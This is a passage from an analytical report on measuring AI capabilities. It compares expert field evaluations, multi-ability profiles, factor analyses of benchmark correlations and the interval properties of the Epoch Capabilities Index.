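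The Frontier Model Forum describes three kinds of evidence for this judgment. The one that takes the fewest resources is a comparison with an older model that the developer already considers safe, using general and field benchmarks to check that the new model is no stronger. If it is stronger, specialists can test it on the bottlenecks. If it overcomes those, the developer can simulate a large part of the threat with people, much as Hong and colleagues did. Even this approach begins with general scores and uses experts more heavily as a model gets closer to the threshold.

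The bottleneck test is better at ruling danger out than at proving it. If experts are right that novices can't skip a certain step, a model that can't help with that step poses little danger, whatever its other scores. A model that passes may still fail at some obstacle nobody tested. But ruling danger out depends on the experts having picked the right step, and the Forum warns that a model that fails at one bottleneck could contribute to harm in ways nobody evaluated.

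Government institutes also report by field. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests leading models for the government, publishes separate findings on areas such as cyber security, chemistry and biology. Its staff can judge a model without adopting the developer's thresholds.

### What separate tests cost

GDPval is the clearest example of how much time and money expert judgment takes. For its main charts, OpenAI collected nine comparisons for each of the 220 tasks, or 1,980 per model, and each comparison took more than an hour. That is about a year of full-time work per model, and over $90,000 at the paper's median wages. OpenAI also trained a model to do the grading. It agreed with human graders 66% of the time, only five percentage points less than they agreed with each other, but OpenAI doesn't consider it a full substitute. The laboratory trial took about 22,600 hours of participants'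 time to answer one main question.

Such studies are also slow. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026, and developers have since replaced all the models in it. The Forum suggests running the most expensive studies periodically to estimate the general level of risk, instead of repeating them for each release. These studies can also show what score on a cheaper test corresponds to real success in the laboratory. This reply is reasonable as long as the relationship between test scores and laboratory success holds for newer models, which only another expensive study can confirm.

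Nobody can sensibly average a 5.2% completion rate, an 83% diagnostic accuracy and a 47.6% share of wins and ties. Dividing each by a human baseline doesn't help much, because the people were students with a search engine in one case, general practitioners in another and experienced professionals in the third. Supporters of separate tests reply, correctly, that a hospital has no use for such an average, but that doesn't help a forecaster who wants a single series covering several years.

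Experts also disagree, as the 71% agreement rate in GDPval shows. More graders per task make the result steadier, and OpenAI used three. Some of the disagreement is part of what is being measured, because two clients may prefer different reports. A fixed answer key can hide disputes or errors, as MMLU's does, even though it looks more objective.

The hardest problem to fix is that outsiders can't easily summarise the results. A journalist or legislator who opens a system card finds dozens of tests with different baselines, then a statement that the model does or doesn't reach a threshold. That statement is simple, but it usually comes from the company that wants to release the model, and there is no agreed rule for deriving it from the scores. The Forum calls choosing what level of performance is worrying one of the most challenging parts of the process. Publishing the thresholds and the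 reasons for them lets other specialists object, which helps legislators who can consult such specialists more than those who have to read the card alone.

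## The case for a profile of several abilities

A legislator who can't make sense of dozens of field-specific tests could still read an ability profile with ten scores. Unlike an average, the profile shows a model's strengths and weaknesses. One profile can also serve readers from many fields, because doctors and lawyers both need a model that reasons well and remembers what it has read.

### Ten abilities from a theory of human intelligence

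To make artificial general intelligence (AGI) measurable, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define it in *A Definition of AGI* as AI that is at least as versatile and proficient in its thinking as a well-educated adult. Their list of ten abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which psychologists developed over a century by finding groups of mental tests on which people's results rise and fall together. Each ability is worth 10 points, divided among narrower skills. In on-the-spot reasoning, for example, working out a hidden rule is worth 4 points and planning is worth 1.

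| Ability (out of 10) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

Both models are now old, but the table shows how a total can hide uneven progress. The total more than doubled, yet three abilities did not improve. Twelve of the 30 points gained came from handling images and sound, so someone who works only with text would have noticed a smaller improvement.

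Neither model could store new long-term memories, such as a correction that a user made the day before. Hendrycks and colleagues note that a system with a total score of 90% but a zero for memory storage would in effect have amnesia. Developers can partly compensate by having a model read a very long record of earlier work each time, but this is expensive and fails on tasks that build on weeks of experience. The researchers therefore recommend publishing the profile alongside the total.

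The scheme describes tasks without prescribing a fixed set of questions, so evaluators can use better tests as they appear, but two evaluators may give the same model different scores.

### Rating the tasks before the model

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025; revised version published in *Nature*, April 2026) first measure what each task demands. They wrote a rubric for each of 18 demands, with levels from 0 to 5 and above and three example tasks per level. Eleven of the demands are general abilities, such as logical reasoning, and five are areas of knowledge. The other two, unfamiliarity and volume, make a task harder without requiring more of any ability. Volume is based on the logarithm of the time a competent person needs to complete the task. METR uses this time as its only measure of difficulty, while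 here it is the basis for one of 18 scales.

In a well-known psychology test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. Predicting where Sally will look for it when she returns might be rated level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks in this way. Its agreement with the consensus of five human raters averaged 0.86, on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good.

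A model's score for knowledge of natural sciences then takes three steps, shown here for Llama-3.1-405B:

1. Keep only the questions on which no other demand is higher than the demand for natural science. This leaves 3,785.
2. Calculate the share of correct answers at each level of that demand.
3. Fit an S-shaped curve to those shares and find the level at which the model succeeds half the time. For this model it is 4.3.

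The model answered about 62% of these questions correctly. If an evaluator added 500 copies of each of the 699 hardest questions, that figure would drop below 40%, but the ability score would still be 4.3 because the share of correct answers at each level would stay the same. Unlike an ECI value, the score also wouldn't change if the researchers added other models to the study. Scores above 5 are less certain because the battery has few questions that hard, and because the curve used by Zhou and colleagues includes an artificial point at level 20 where success is zero.

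Comparing a model's abilities with a benchmark's demands can explain results that otherwise look contradictory. On four tests that supposedly all measure reasoning, a small DeepSeek model scored 90.5% on GSM8K, 59.1% on GPQA (graduate-level science questions), and 61.8% and 13.3% on the easier and harder halves of the OlymMATH competition problems. The model's reasoning abilities were between 4.2 and 4.5, far above what a typical GSM8K question requires but close to or below the demands of the hardest OlymMATH problems. GPQA requires less reasoning than the easier OlymMATH problems but much more scientific knowledge.

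None of the 20 benchmarks both covered a good range of the demands it claimed to test and kept other demands low. This gives reason to doubt the radar charts that many developers publish, with axes labelled "reasoning" or "knowledge". Zhou and colleagues point out in their supplement that such charts often show only average accuracy on groups of benchmarks. A model that scores 70% on the logic axis and 50% on another isn't necessarily better at logic than at the other ability, since the logic questions may be easier.

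To check whether the scales predict performance, the researchers trained a simple statistical predictor for each of 15 models, using the demand ratings and the model's record of successes and failures. They measured how often the predictor gave a randomly chosen success a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would score 50%. The predictors averaged 84% on new questions from familiar tasks, 81% on tasks left out of the training data and 75% on entire benchmarks left out. A language model trained on the text of the questions did equally well on familiar tasks, but fell to 79% on new tasks and much further on new benchmarks.

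These results are good evidence for rating tasks, but only indirect evidence for the ability profile, because the predictor doesn't use the 18 ability scores. In the 2025 version of the study, six of the scales predicted almost as well as the full set, so a buyer may not need all 18.

### Levels that experts describe

Zhou and colleagues' method needs questions that someone can mark, and few good ones exist for creativity or social skills. The OECD uses expert judgement where tests are missing. Its nine indicators, released in June 2025, cover language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, critical thinking, knowledge and memory, vision, handling objects, and robotic intelligence.

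The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* explains how about 30 computer scientists, psychologists and testing experts described five levels for each ability. Level 1 covers solved problems, such as finding information with a search engine, and level 5 covers everything that people can do with the ability. The experts use benchmarks, competitions and studies of individual systems to look for the highest level at which AI performs robustly and reliably. In the first release, the OECD placed AI at level 2 or 3 on every indicator.

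A policymaker can read the descriptions of levels 3 and 4 and understand what would have to change, without interpreting any tests. But the ratings describe the state of the art across all systems, so a buyer can't use them to compare two products. The ratings also become outdated quickly. The experts settled the first ones in November 2024 and planned the first update for early 2026. Because each scale has only five levels, AI can improve considerably without its rating changing. The OECD also acknowledges that some scales compare AI with average people and others with experts, so a 3 on one scale may not equal a 3 on another.

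### When people and models find different things hard

Researchers can also infer the dimensions from the scores. In 2026, researchers extended the Epoch Capabilities Index from one dimension to four after adding groups of people to the list of test-takers. In the original equation, a test-taker with a higher capability has a higher expected score on every benchmark, but people don't fit that pattern. Science and engineering graduates score 98% on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI, while highly skilled people from other fields score 22% on the hardest GPQA questions, slightly below chance. Many models do well on GPQA and badly on the puzzles, so a single number per test-taker can't rank people and these models correctly on both tests.

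The extended version gives each test-taker four capabilities and each benchmark four weights:

score = g + (1 − g) × σ(a₁C₁ + a₂C₂ + a₃C₃ + a₄C₄ − D)

Each C is a capability, each a is its weight in the benchmark, and g is the score from guessing. D and σ mean the same as in Epoch AI's equation. The researchers named the dimensions afterwards, based on the benchmarks that depended most on each one: fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (long tasks), and older question-answering tests. In August 2026 the leading models were ahead of every human group on the science dimension. On fluid intelligence they were probably ahead of the average person but behind experts. Developers have released stronger models since.

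The four dimensions are less objective than their statistical origin suggests. Only 6% of the possible scores were available. Repeated runs of the calculation produced different dimensions until the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as skilled generalists at everything, and that new models in a family tend to improve on older ones. Even with these assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently on agentic capabilities.

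Because the equation adds the four capabilities together, a strong one can make up for a weak one. It therefore poorly describes work in which one weak capability limits overall performance. The researchers also tried a version in which a benchmark requires every capability at once, but the calculation didn't reach a stable answer.

### Who chooses the dimensions

Taking the list of abilities from psychology prevents anyone from quietly dropping an ability after a model does badly on it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the ten-ability scheme with this advantage, but notes that the theory doesn't determine how to adapt the tests to AI or how to weight the results.

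Other researchers have made those choices differently. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also starts from CHC theory, but keeps only five domains and gives half the total weight to sensory and motor skills. A model with perfect marks in the other four domains and no body would score 50%. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills and touch, so lacking a body would not lower the same model's score on their metric. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reduces the ten abilities to two dimensions and assigns vision and hearing to neither. Without those two abilities, GPT-4's total would be 34% and GPT-5's would be 59%, so the gain between them would be 25 points instead of 30.

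Researchers disagree more fundamentally about whether human categories suit machines at all. Hendrycks and colleagues give working memory and speed a fifth of the total score, while Zhou and colleagues leave both out of their scales as uninformative about AI. The case for excluding speed is clearer, because a model's response time depends partly on its hardware, which the developer can change quickly. The argument for human categories is strongest where AI may do jobs designed for people. The OECD adds that human abilities change little over time, so the scale stays stable as AI improves. Still, no choice of categories is neutral. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that every such list reflects a culture, and the OECD drafted a tenth indicator, for consciousness, that it left out of the first release.

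The dimensions also overlap. Understanding a film takes vision, hearing and working memory, so one weakness can lower several scores and look like several problems. However, in the questions that Zhou and colleagues rated, only two pairs of demands had a correlation above 0.8, so most of the scales describe different features of a task. Finding out whether models' abilities also vary separately requires comparing results across many models.

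### How profiles turn back into single numbers

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their total can mislead, but they put it in their abstract. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), released the same month, quotes the totals (giving GPT-5 58% instead of 57%) and objects that an average lets strength in one ability hide the complete absence of another. Multiplying the ten scores instead of adding them would fix that, but GPT-4 and GPT-5 would then both get zero because neither can store memories, so the total would not show any progress between them. The OECD suggests treating level 5 on every scale as a possible mark of human-level AI. This avoids averaging, but it shows only whether AI has reached that point, not how close it is.

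In May 2026, within a year of publishing its profile of AI on nine indicators, the OECD reduced it to a single number for each occupation, the "AI Capability Gap index". The index combines the differences between AI's levels on the nine indicators and the levels the occupation requires. A small gap means that AI is close to having the abilities the job needs. Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks but could there be an upside?* points out that a data-entry clerk and a warehouse worker may both count as highly exposed, although the threats to their jobs are entirely different. They would need different retraining programmes, which a government could plan only by going back to the nine scores.

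The organisers of CALAMITA, an Italian project for evaluating language models, chose not to average their results into a single score or name a winner. *Challenging the Abilities of Large Language Models in Italian* (Nissim, Croce and colleagues, 2025) describes the project, which brought together more than 80 contributors from 31 institutions, including journalists and public-sector workers. It tested four open-weight models on 22 challenges with 95 sub-tasks, from translation and summarising to common sense and fairness. The organisers grouped the challenges by ability and encouraged contributors to choose a measure suited to each task.

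This suits researchers who want to know where models fail in Italian. However, the results are not on a common scale, so they are harder to read than a ten-score profile. A company choosing between the four models would have to decide which tasks resemble its own work and how much each matters. That takes longer than reading a ranking, but the company knows its needs better than the organisers do.

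## Is there one general ability behind the scores?

Averaging CALAMITA's 95 sub-tasks would have lost little information if the same models had led on all of them, because anyone could then have guessed a model's rank on one sub-task from its rank on another. *AI Cartography* (2026) presents the two extreme possibilities as statistical models. In one, every benchmark measures a separate, unrelated ability. In the other, a single ability accounts for everything the benchmarks have in common.

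Published scores are much closer to the second extreme. Epoch AI calculates rank correlations between the benchmarks in its database, where 1 means two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated. The median correlation is 0.73 overall, 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and still 0.68 for benchmarks from different categories. Supporters of a single index cite these correlations as their main evidence. The dispute is over what produces them and how much information a single number leaves out.

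### Factor analysis with three benchmarks

The same pattern appears in people. In 1904, Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a single quantity, *g* or general intelligence, to explain it (Krakauer, 2026, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*). Factor analysis, which grew out of this idea, is a method for finding a small number of unseen quantities, called factors, that could have produced a table of correlations.

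Suppose that many models take three benchmarks, and the scores correlate like this:

| | Coding | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 1 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Mathematics | 0.72 | 1 | 0.56 |
| Biology | 0.63 | 0.56 | 1 |

If one factor lies behind all three benchmarks, each benchmark's correlation with that factor is called its loading. The correlation between two benchmarks is then the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.9 for coding, 0.8 for mathematics and 0.7 for biology reproduce the table exactly. For example, the correlation between coding and mathematics is 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. The square of a loading is the share of a benchmark's variation that the factor accounts for, which here is 81%, 64% and 49%, or 65% on average. The rest is noise and any ability that only one of the benchmarks requires.

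Three loadings can reproduce most sets of three positive correlations, so this example could hardly have given evidence against a single factor. Twelve benchmarks provide a real test because just twelve loadings must reproduce 66 correlations.

Studies report a factor's size in two ways that are easy to confuse. In the example, the factor accounts for 65% of all the variation but 100% of the common variance, which is the part that the benchmarks share. Some researchers use principal component analysis, a related method that doesn't separate out the variation unique to each benchmark, so their percentages refer to all the variation.

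A general factor is the single dimension that accounts for most of the shared variation in scores. If it is strong, one number is a good summary of how these models differ on these tests. But it describes only differences between models, so it cannot reveal an ability that every model has to the same degree or that every model lacks. For example, neither GPT-4 nor GPT-5 could store new long-term memories, so a factor analysis of the two would have missed this weakness, which any employer would notice.

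### How separate abilities can correlate

Krakauer distinguishes between *g* as a statistical pattern and *g* as a real capacity that causes it. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that the pattern could arise without the capacity. Suppose that models vary in three unrelated skills: arithmetic, recalling facts and following long instructions. One benchmark requires arithmetic and recall, another requires recall and following instructions, and the third requires following instructions and arithmetic. Any two benchmarks share one skill, so if the skills count equally, every pair of benchmarks has a correlation of 0.5. Factor analysis then yields a single factor that accounts for half of all the variation, about as much as *g* does in people, even though no skill is used in all three benchmarks.

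Two later theories of human intelligence developed this objection by explaining the correlations between test scores without a single cause. According to mutualism, abilities start out separate and help one another grow. For example, a child who reads well learns more words and then reads better. According to process overlap theory, different tests require overlapping sets of mental processes.

A general factor can arise in more ways with AI models. Developers train them on much the same text from the internet, and each new generation is meant to improve on the last at everything. Epoch AI points out that correlations also depend on how far apart the models were released. Its data on METR's time horizons run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and almost any test would rank those two the same way.

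Krakauer checked how much the time trend matters by subtracting it from 19 models' scores on the same five benchmarks. The first component's share of the variation fell from 90% to 77%. So models that scored well for their release date on one benchmark still tended to do so on the others, although 19 models is a small sample.

### Zhu's two tests of economic benchmarks

In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) asked whether benchmarks of paid work measure anything that other benchmarks don't. The data came from Artificial Analysis' leaderboard on July 6, 2026, and covered twelve benchmarks and 421 model configurations (the same model at two reasoning settings counts as two). Four of the benchmarks were economic: GDPval, Terminal-Bench 2.1 (work on a computer's command line), τ²-Bench (tasks that require tools) and τ³-Banking (banking procedures with several steps). The other eight included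 science questions, physics problems and long documents. The main results come from the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks.

Zhu set four hypotheses and their pass marks in advance. By the file timestamps, the plan predates the data by 59 minutes.

| Hypothesis | Pass mark | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One factor dominates | Over 50% of common variance | 74.5% |
| It reflects release date | R² of at least 0.30, and a drop of at least 15 points after adjusting for date | R² of 0.505, drop of 14.9 points |
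| Economic benchmarks form their own factor | The preset rule keeps such a factor | It keeps only one factor in all |
| Several factors predict economic scores better than an average | A reliable gain overall, and on most of the four | Yes, with linear methods |

The 74.5% comes from a three-factor calculation, because a one-factor calculation would give 100% by definition. In a principal component analysis, the first component accounts for 79.4% of all the variation.

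Release date accounts for about half of the variation in the first factor (R² = 0.505). When Zhu removed the date trend from every benchmark, the factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for that drop runs from −5 to 33 points, so the data are consistent with both no effect and a large one. With one entry per model instead of one per setting, the share fell 24.1 points from 90.2%. Zhu doesn't treat the date trend as an error to remove, since newer models really are better. But a leaderboard of models released months apart ranks them largely by age, so it does little to help someone choose between models released this month.

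Zhu used parallel analysis to decide how many factors to keep. In this method, the researcher generates random tables of the same shape as the real one and keeps a factor only if it is larger than chance would normally produce. A factor's size is its eigenvalue, and the eigenvalues for twelve benchmarks add up to 12. The first factor's eigenvalue was 9.53, far above its threshold of 1.79, but the second's was 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57. Zhu therefore kept one factor, and the result was the same after the adjustment for date. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, all four economic benchmarks loaded mainly on the same one, as did a test of factual knowledge and a harder command-line test. Zhu's plan had grouped the harder command-line test with the economic benchmarks, but the final analysis counted it as scientific coding.

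In the second test, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven, first using their plain average and then three factors. The average was already a good predictor, with an R² of 0.771. Using three factors raised this to 0.808 and cut the typical error from 0.47 to 0.43 standard deviations. The gain was clear for three of the four economic benchmarks and uncertain for τ²-Bench.

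These figures come from ridge regression, which adds up weighted inputs. With two decision-tree methods, the result reversed, and three factors did worse than the average on all four benchmarks. There is good reason to give the ridge result more weight, because both tree methods made larger errors than ridge regression when given only the average, and 96 cases are few for methods of this kind. But the plan hadn't specified a method, so this part of the finding depends on a choice Zhu made later.

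### Why both of Zhu's verdicts can hold

The two tests have very different thresholds. The first component accounted for 9.53 of the 12 units, leaving 2.47 for the other eleven. To count as a factor in a sample of 96, the second component needed almost two thirds of that remainder. It had more than a third, which was enough to improve a prediction.

Suppose two models both average 60, but the first is strong on the command line and weak in physics, while the second is the opposite. Their identical averages lead to the same predicted GDPval score. A prediction based on three factors can favour the first model, and it will be right slightly more often if GDPval depends on the same skills as command-line work.

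These results don't show that paid work is a separate ability. The gain was somewhat larger, on average, for the eight non-economic benchmarks, so the information the average misses is spread across the whole set. When Zhu hid one economic benchmark, the other three economic benchmarks were also still among the predictors. Zhu concludes that a single index captures most of what distinguishes models, but that leaderboards should still publish the separate scores.

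### Why researchers count one, three, five or eight factors

Other researchers have found very different numbers of factors. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found three in models from 2020 to early 2023: comprehension, reasoning and predicting text. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found one dominant factor in a much larger set of models, with an average correlation of 0.73 between tests, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, kept five factors. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, kept eight, while *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) again reports one.

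| Study | Models | Tests | Rule for stopping | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Balance of fit and simplicity | 3 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Parallel analysis, then a check of fit | 1 general, 1 minor |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Parallel analysis | 5 |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Eigenvalue above 1, and 85% of variance | 8 |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | Parallel analysis | 1 |
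| Zhu | 96 | 12 | Parallel analysis | 1 |

A researcher can always extract another factor, and each one usually accounts for less variation than the one before, so the number of factors depends on the rule for stopping. One rule keeps only factors with an eigenvalue above 1, which account for more variation than an average benchmark does. Under an 85% rule, the researcher adds factors until together they account for 85% of the variation, however small the last ones are. Other rules allow another factor for almost any improvement in fit. In Zhu's data, parallel analysis gives one factor, while the Bayesian information criterion, which weighs fit against complexity, gives four.

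Ilić and Gignac also found that parallel analysis pointed to one factor, but a one-factor model fitted the scores too poorly to accept. They had expected four narrower abilities below the general one and ended up with only one, which combined reading and knowledge. Maimon and colleagues say that eight isn't the uniquely correct number of factors and that they chose it partly because the factors were easy to interpret.

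The number of models also affects how many factors an analysis keeps. Chance correlations shrink as the sample grows, so a factor can explain less variance and still exceed what chance would produce. This probably helps to explain why Kearns could keep five factors.

The choice of tests matters at least as much, because nobody can find a factor for an ability that no test requires. The *ADELE technical blog*, on the website of Lexin Zhou, first author of the study that rated tasks on 18 demands, attributes the conflicting counts partly to sets of tests that are too narrow. Zhu left out the only benchmark with images because too few models had been tested on it, so the dominant factor in that study is general only across text. A "general" factor can be even narrower. *AGC-Bench* (2026) tests 83 models only in six areas of creativity, and one factor accounts for 81.5% of the variation, even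 though much of it remains after the researchers remove the effect of abstract reasoning.

### Whether the general factor is only model size

Kearns objects most directly to the dominant factor. In a standard factor analysis of 19 reasoning tasks, the first factor accounted for 72% of the common variance, and models' scores on it rose with their number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model (R² = 0.474). Kearns concludes that the factor is a stand-in for size and calls it illusory. When the analysis includes size explicitly and transforms the scores to an S-shaped scale, the three largest factors account for 41%, 36% and 14%.

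But the transformation alone, without any information about size, produces almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%). The general factor therefore shrank because of how Kearns scaled the scores. Zhu acknowledges misreading this result when setting the 15-point pass mark. A simpler and more informative check in the thesis controls for size, which lowers the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. Among models of equal size, those that do well on one task therefore still tend to do well on others.

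A correlation between the general factor and model size wouldn't make the factor illusory. Larger models may do better on most tests because size gives them one ability that all the tests require, or because it improves several separate abilities. The statistics can't distinguish between these explanations.

Burnell and colleagues offer better evidence that a model can be stronger in one ability and weaker in another. In their data, models with instruction tuning (training to follow requests) scored higher on reasoning and lower on text prediction than models without it. The study is only suggestive, though, because it covered just 29 models and its statistical analysis fit the data poorly.

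Krakauer argues that the general factor has weakened since developers began training models to reason at length. The first component's share fell from 92% among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among only four released after September 2024. Zhu found a share of 79.4% across 96 configurations in 2026, which doesn't suggest the factor is disappearing, though the benchmarks were different.

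### "Claudiness" and specialisation by developer

If developers specialise, their models should differ in consistent ways even after the general factor is removed. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes one such difference. The first principal component of its data accounts for about half the variation, and the second is on the borderline of what chance would produce. Models with high values on the second component tend to score high on agent tasks, such as operating a computer, and low on video and the hardest level of FrontierMath. The five models with the highest values were all Claude models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI.

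The prediction errors of the Epoch Capabilities Index are consistent with this. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on coding and worse on images, while Gemini models did worse than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and better on the image benchmark. They call this weak evidence that Anthropic and Google DeepMind optimise for different things. Both this analysis and the "Claudiness" analysis use Epoch AI's collection of scores, so their results are not independent.

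Krakauer interprets the correlations that remain after removing the first component as evidence of specialisation. Their average of −0.24 is weak evidence of a trade-off between skills, because the five benchmarks had nearly equal weights in that component, and removing such a component pushes the average to about −0.25 whatever the models' skills. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science remained positively correlated, as did school arithmetic and short programming tasks. These exceptions are more informative and suggest two small groups of related skills.

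Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce the same dominant factor. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, and improving it raises performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and developers do all of it because customers want models that can do many things. Claudiness is a bit of evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on agentic coding didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

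An index would summarise past scores equally well in both worlds. In the contingent world, though, it would be less reliable for predicting performance in new fields, because a high general score would be weak evidence of ability in a field where the developer had done no work.

### What would settle the matter

More correlations from leaderboards won't show which of the two worlds we are in, because scores would rise together in either. Epoch AI proposes finding a benchmark that measures something unusual and that no model has seen in training, then checking whether its scores follow the general factor. If they do, that is evidence for the deep world. But outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't be sure what is unusual for a model. Benchmarks on which the leading models do badly also attract more attention, which could bias the choice of benchmark.

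An experiment on a single model would be more direct. A developer could give it extra training in one field, such as law, and test it before and after on fields that have little in common with law. Large gains in all of them would support the deep view, while gains only in law would support the contingent view. Burnell and colleagues proposed a similar experiment in 2023, which involved altering models and giving every version the same tests. Developers are best placed to run such an experiment because they control the training and know what it contained.

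Zhu identifies two missing checks on whether paid work is a separate dimension. One is to hide all four economic benchmarks at once, so that none can help predict another. The other is to fix the three factors in advance and test the pattern on a new set of scores. If the pattern held and still improved predictions of economic scores, the case for a separate dimension would be much stronger. Both checks compare benchmarks only with other benchmarks, so Zhu also wants to know whether the scores predict how well models do professional work outside the leaderboard.

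## Do equal steps on a common scale mean equal gains?

A scale that ranked all models correctly could still get the distances between them wrong, even if a single ability lay behind every benchmark. Epoch AI describes its index as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150, and a steeper trend means faster progress. Critics reply that AI capability has no scale on which such comparisons make sense. If they are right, better data alone can't settle whether AI progress is speeding up.

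### Rankings, thermometers and IQ

Finishing places in a race form a ranking scale. Second place is better than third, but the gap between them could be one second or an hour. On an equal-interval scale, a step is the same size everywhere. Warming a room from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius raises its temperature as much as warming it from 20 to 30, and in Fahrenheit both are increases of 18 degrees.

Equal steps on early thermometers did not necessarily mean equal changes in temperature. Mercury and alcohol expand slightly differently as they warm, so two thermometers that give the same reading at 0 and 50 degrees can give different readings in between. Both rank temperatures correctly, but nobody could say which one had equal steps until physicists used the laws of heat to define temperature independently of any liquid.

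Psychologists have no such theory of intelligence. Traditionally, the makers of an IQ test rank people by their results and then assign scores that follow a bell curve around 100. Moving from 85 to 100 takes a person past about 34% of the population, but moving from 130 to 145 only about 2%. Both steps are 15 points because the test's makers chose that curve, so we can't tell from the scores whether the two steps are equal gains in intelligence. The psychologist Joel Michell has long criticised his field for assuming, without testing it, that mental traits come in measurable amounts.

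A claim needs equal steps if replacing the scores with others in the same order could make it false. Such a change could falsify "Anna is as far ahead of Ben as Ben is of Carl", but not "Anna scores higher than Ben".

### Where ECI's spacing comes from

The spacing of ECI follows from the S-shaped curve in Epoch AI's equation. With a slope of 1, raising a benchmark score from 27% to 50% takes one unit of capability, and so does raising it from 73% to 88%. If the curve were a straight line, the first rise would take about one and a half times as much capability as the second.

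Ho and colleagues tried such a line, cut off at 0% and 100%. It fitted the scores about as well as the curve did (R² of 0.868 against 0.864) and predicted scores left out of the fit about as well too. The benchmark results therefore gave little reason to prefer one spacing to the other.

Some alternatives fit exactly as well, and no amount of data could rule them out. Suppose that someone replaces each capability C with K = e^C and each difficulty D with T = e^D. Epoch AI's equation then becomes:

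score = K^α / (K^α + T^α)

This version predicts the same score for every model on every benchmark, but it stretches the upper end of the scale.

| | Original scale (C) | Stretched scale (K) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 5.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.81 | 6.1 |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 14.2 |

The step from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 is four times as large as the step from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the original scale, and about seven times as large on the stretched scale. Steady progress on the original scale becomes exponential growth on the stretched scale.

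Steps on Epoch AI's version of the scale are equal in a limited sense. On any one benchmark, a gain of a given number of points multiplies the odds of success by the same factor, wherever on the scale the gain starts. Ten ECI points multiply the odds by about 2.2 on WeirdML and by about 8.2 on ARC-AGI, which has a steeper slope.

Equal gains in odds need not matter equally to users. Going from 33% to 50% doubles the odds of success, and so does going from 98% to 99%. The first gain may matter more in a system that proposes new drugs to test, and the second in one that sets drug doses. Epoch AI warns that other quantities need not rise linearly with ECI, and gives METR's time horizon as its main example.

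### Converting capability into hours

To make their scale easier to interpret, Ho and colleagues matched it to METR's results. They fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models that had both, and kept the rest for checking. The result, with the horizon in minutes, was:

time horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

The R² was 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data. FrontierMath had an R² of 0.97, but that was based on only about ten models.

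The leading models had been gaining about 0.55 units of capability a year. Under the formula, that multiplies the horizon by exp(3.69 × 0.55), or about 7.6, every year. Starting from GPT-5, two years at that pace would look like this:

| | Capability | ECI | Predicted time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 150 | 3 hours |
| One year later | 3.20 | 163 | 23 hours |
| Two years later | 3.75 | 176 | 175 hours |

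ECI rose by 13 points in each year, while the hours rose by 20 in the first year and 152 in the second. A chart of the same models would suggest steady improvement if it plotted ECI and sharp acceleration if it plotted hours.

The paper's text gives a doubling time of around 5 months, but the arithmetic in its footnote gives about 4, which the formula supports. Five months would match the slowest growth rate in the 95% interval, 0.45 units a year.

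Small errors on the common scale become large errors in the time horizon. Ho and colleagues extrapolate to about 4.4 units by October 2028 and convert this to a horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. Their formula gives 11 weeks for 4.4 units and almost 17 for 4.5, so an extra tenth of a unit raises the horizon by nearly half. These are 168-hour weeks, so someone working 40 hours a week would need more than 70 weeks to work the same number of hours.

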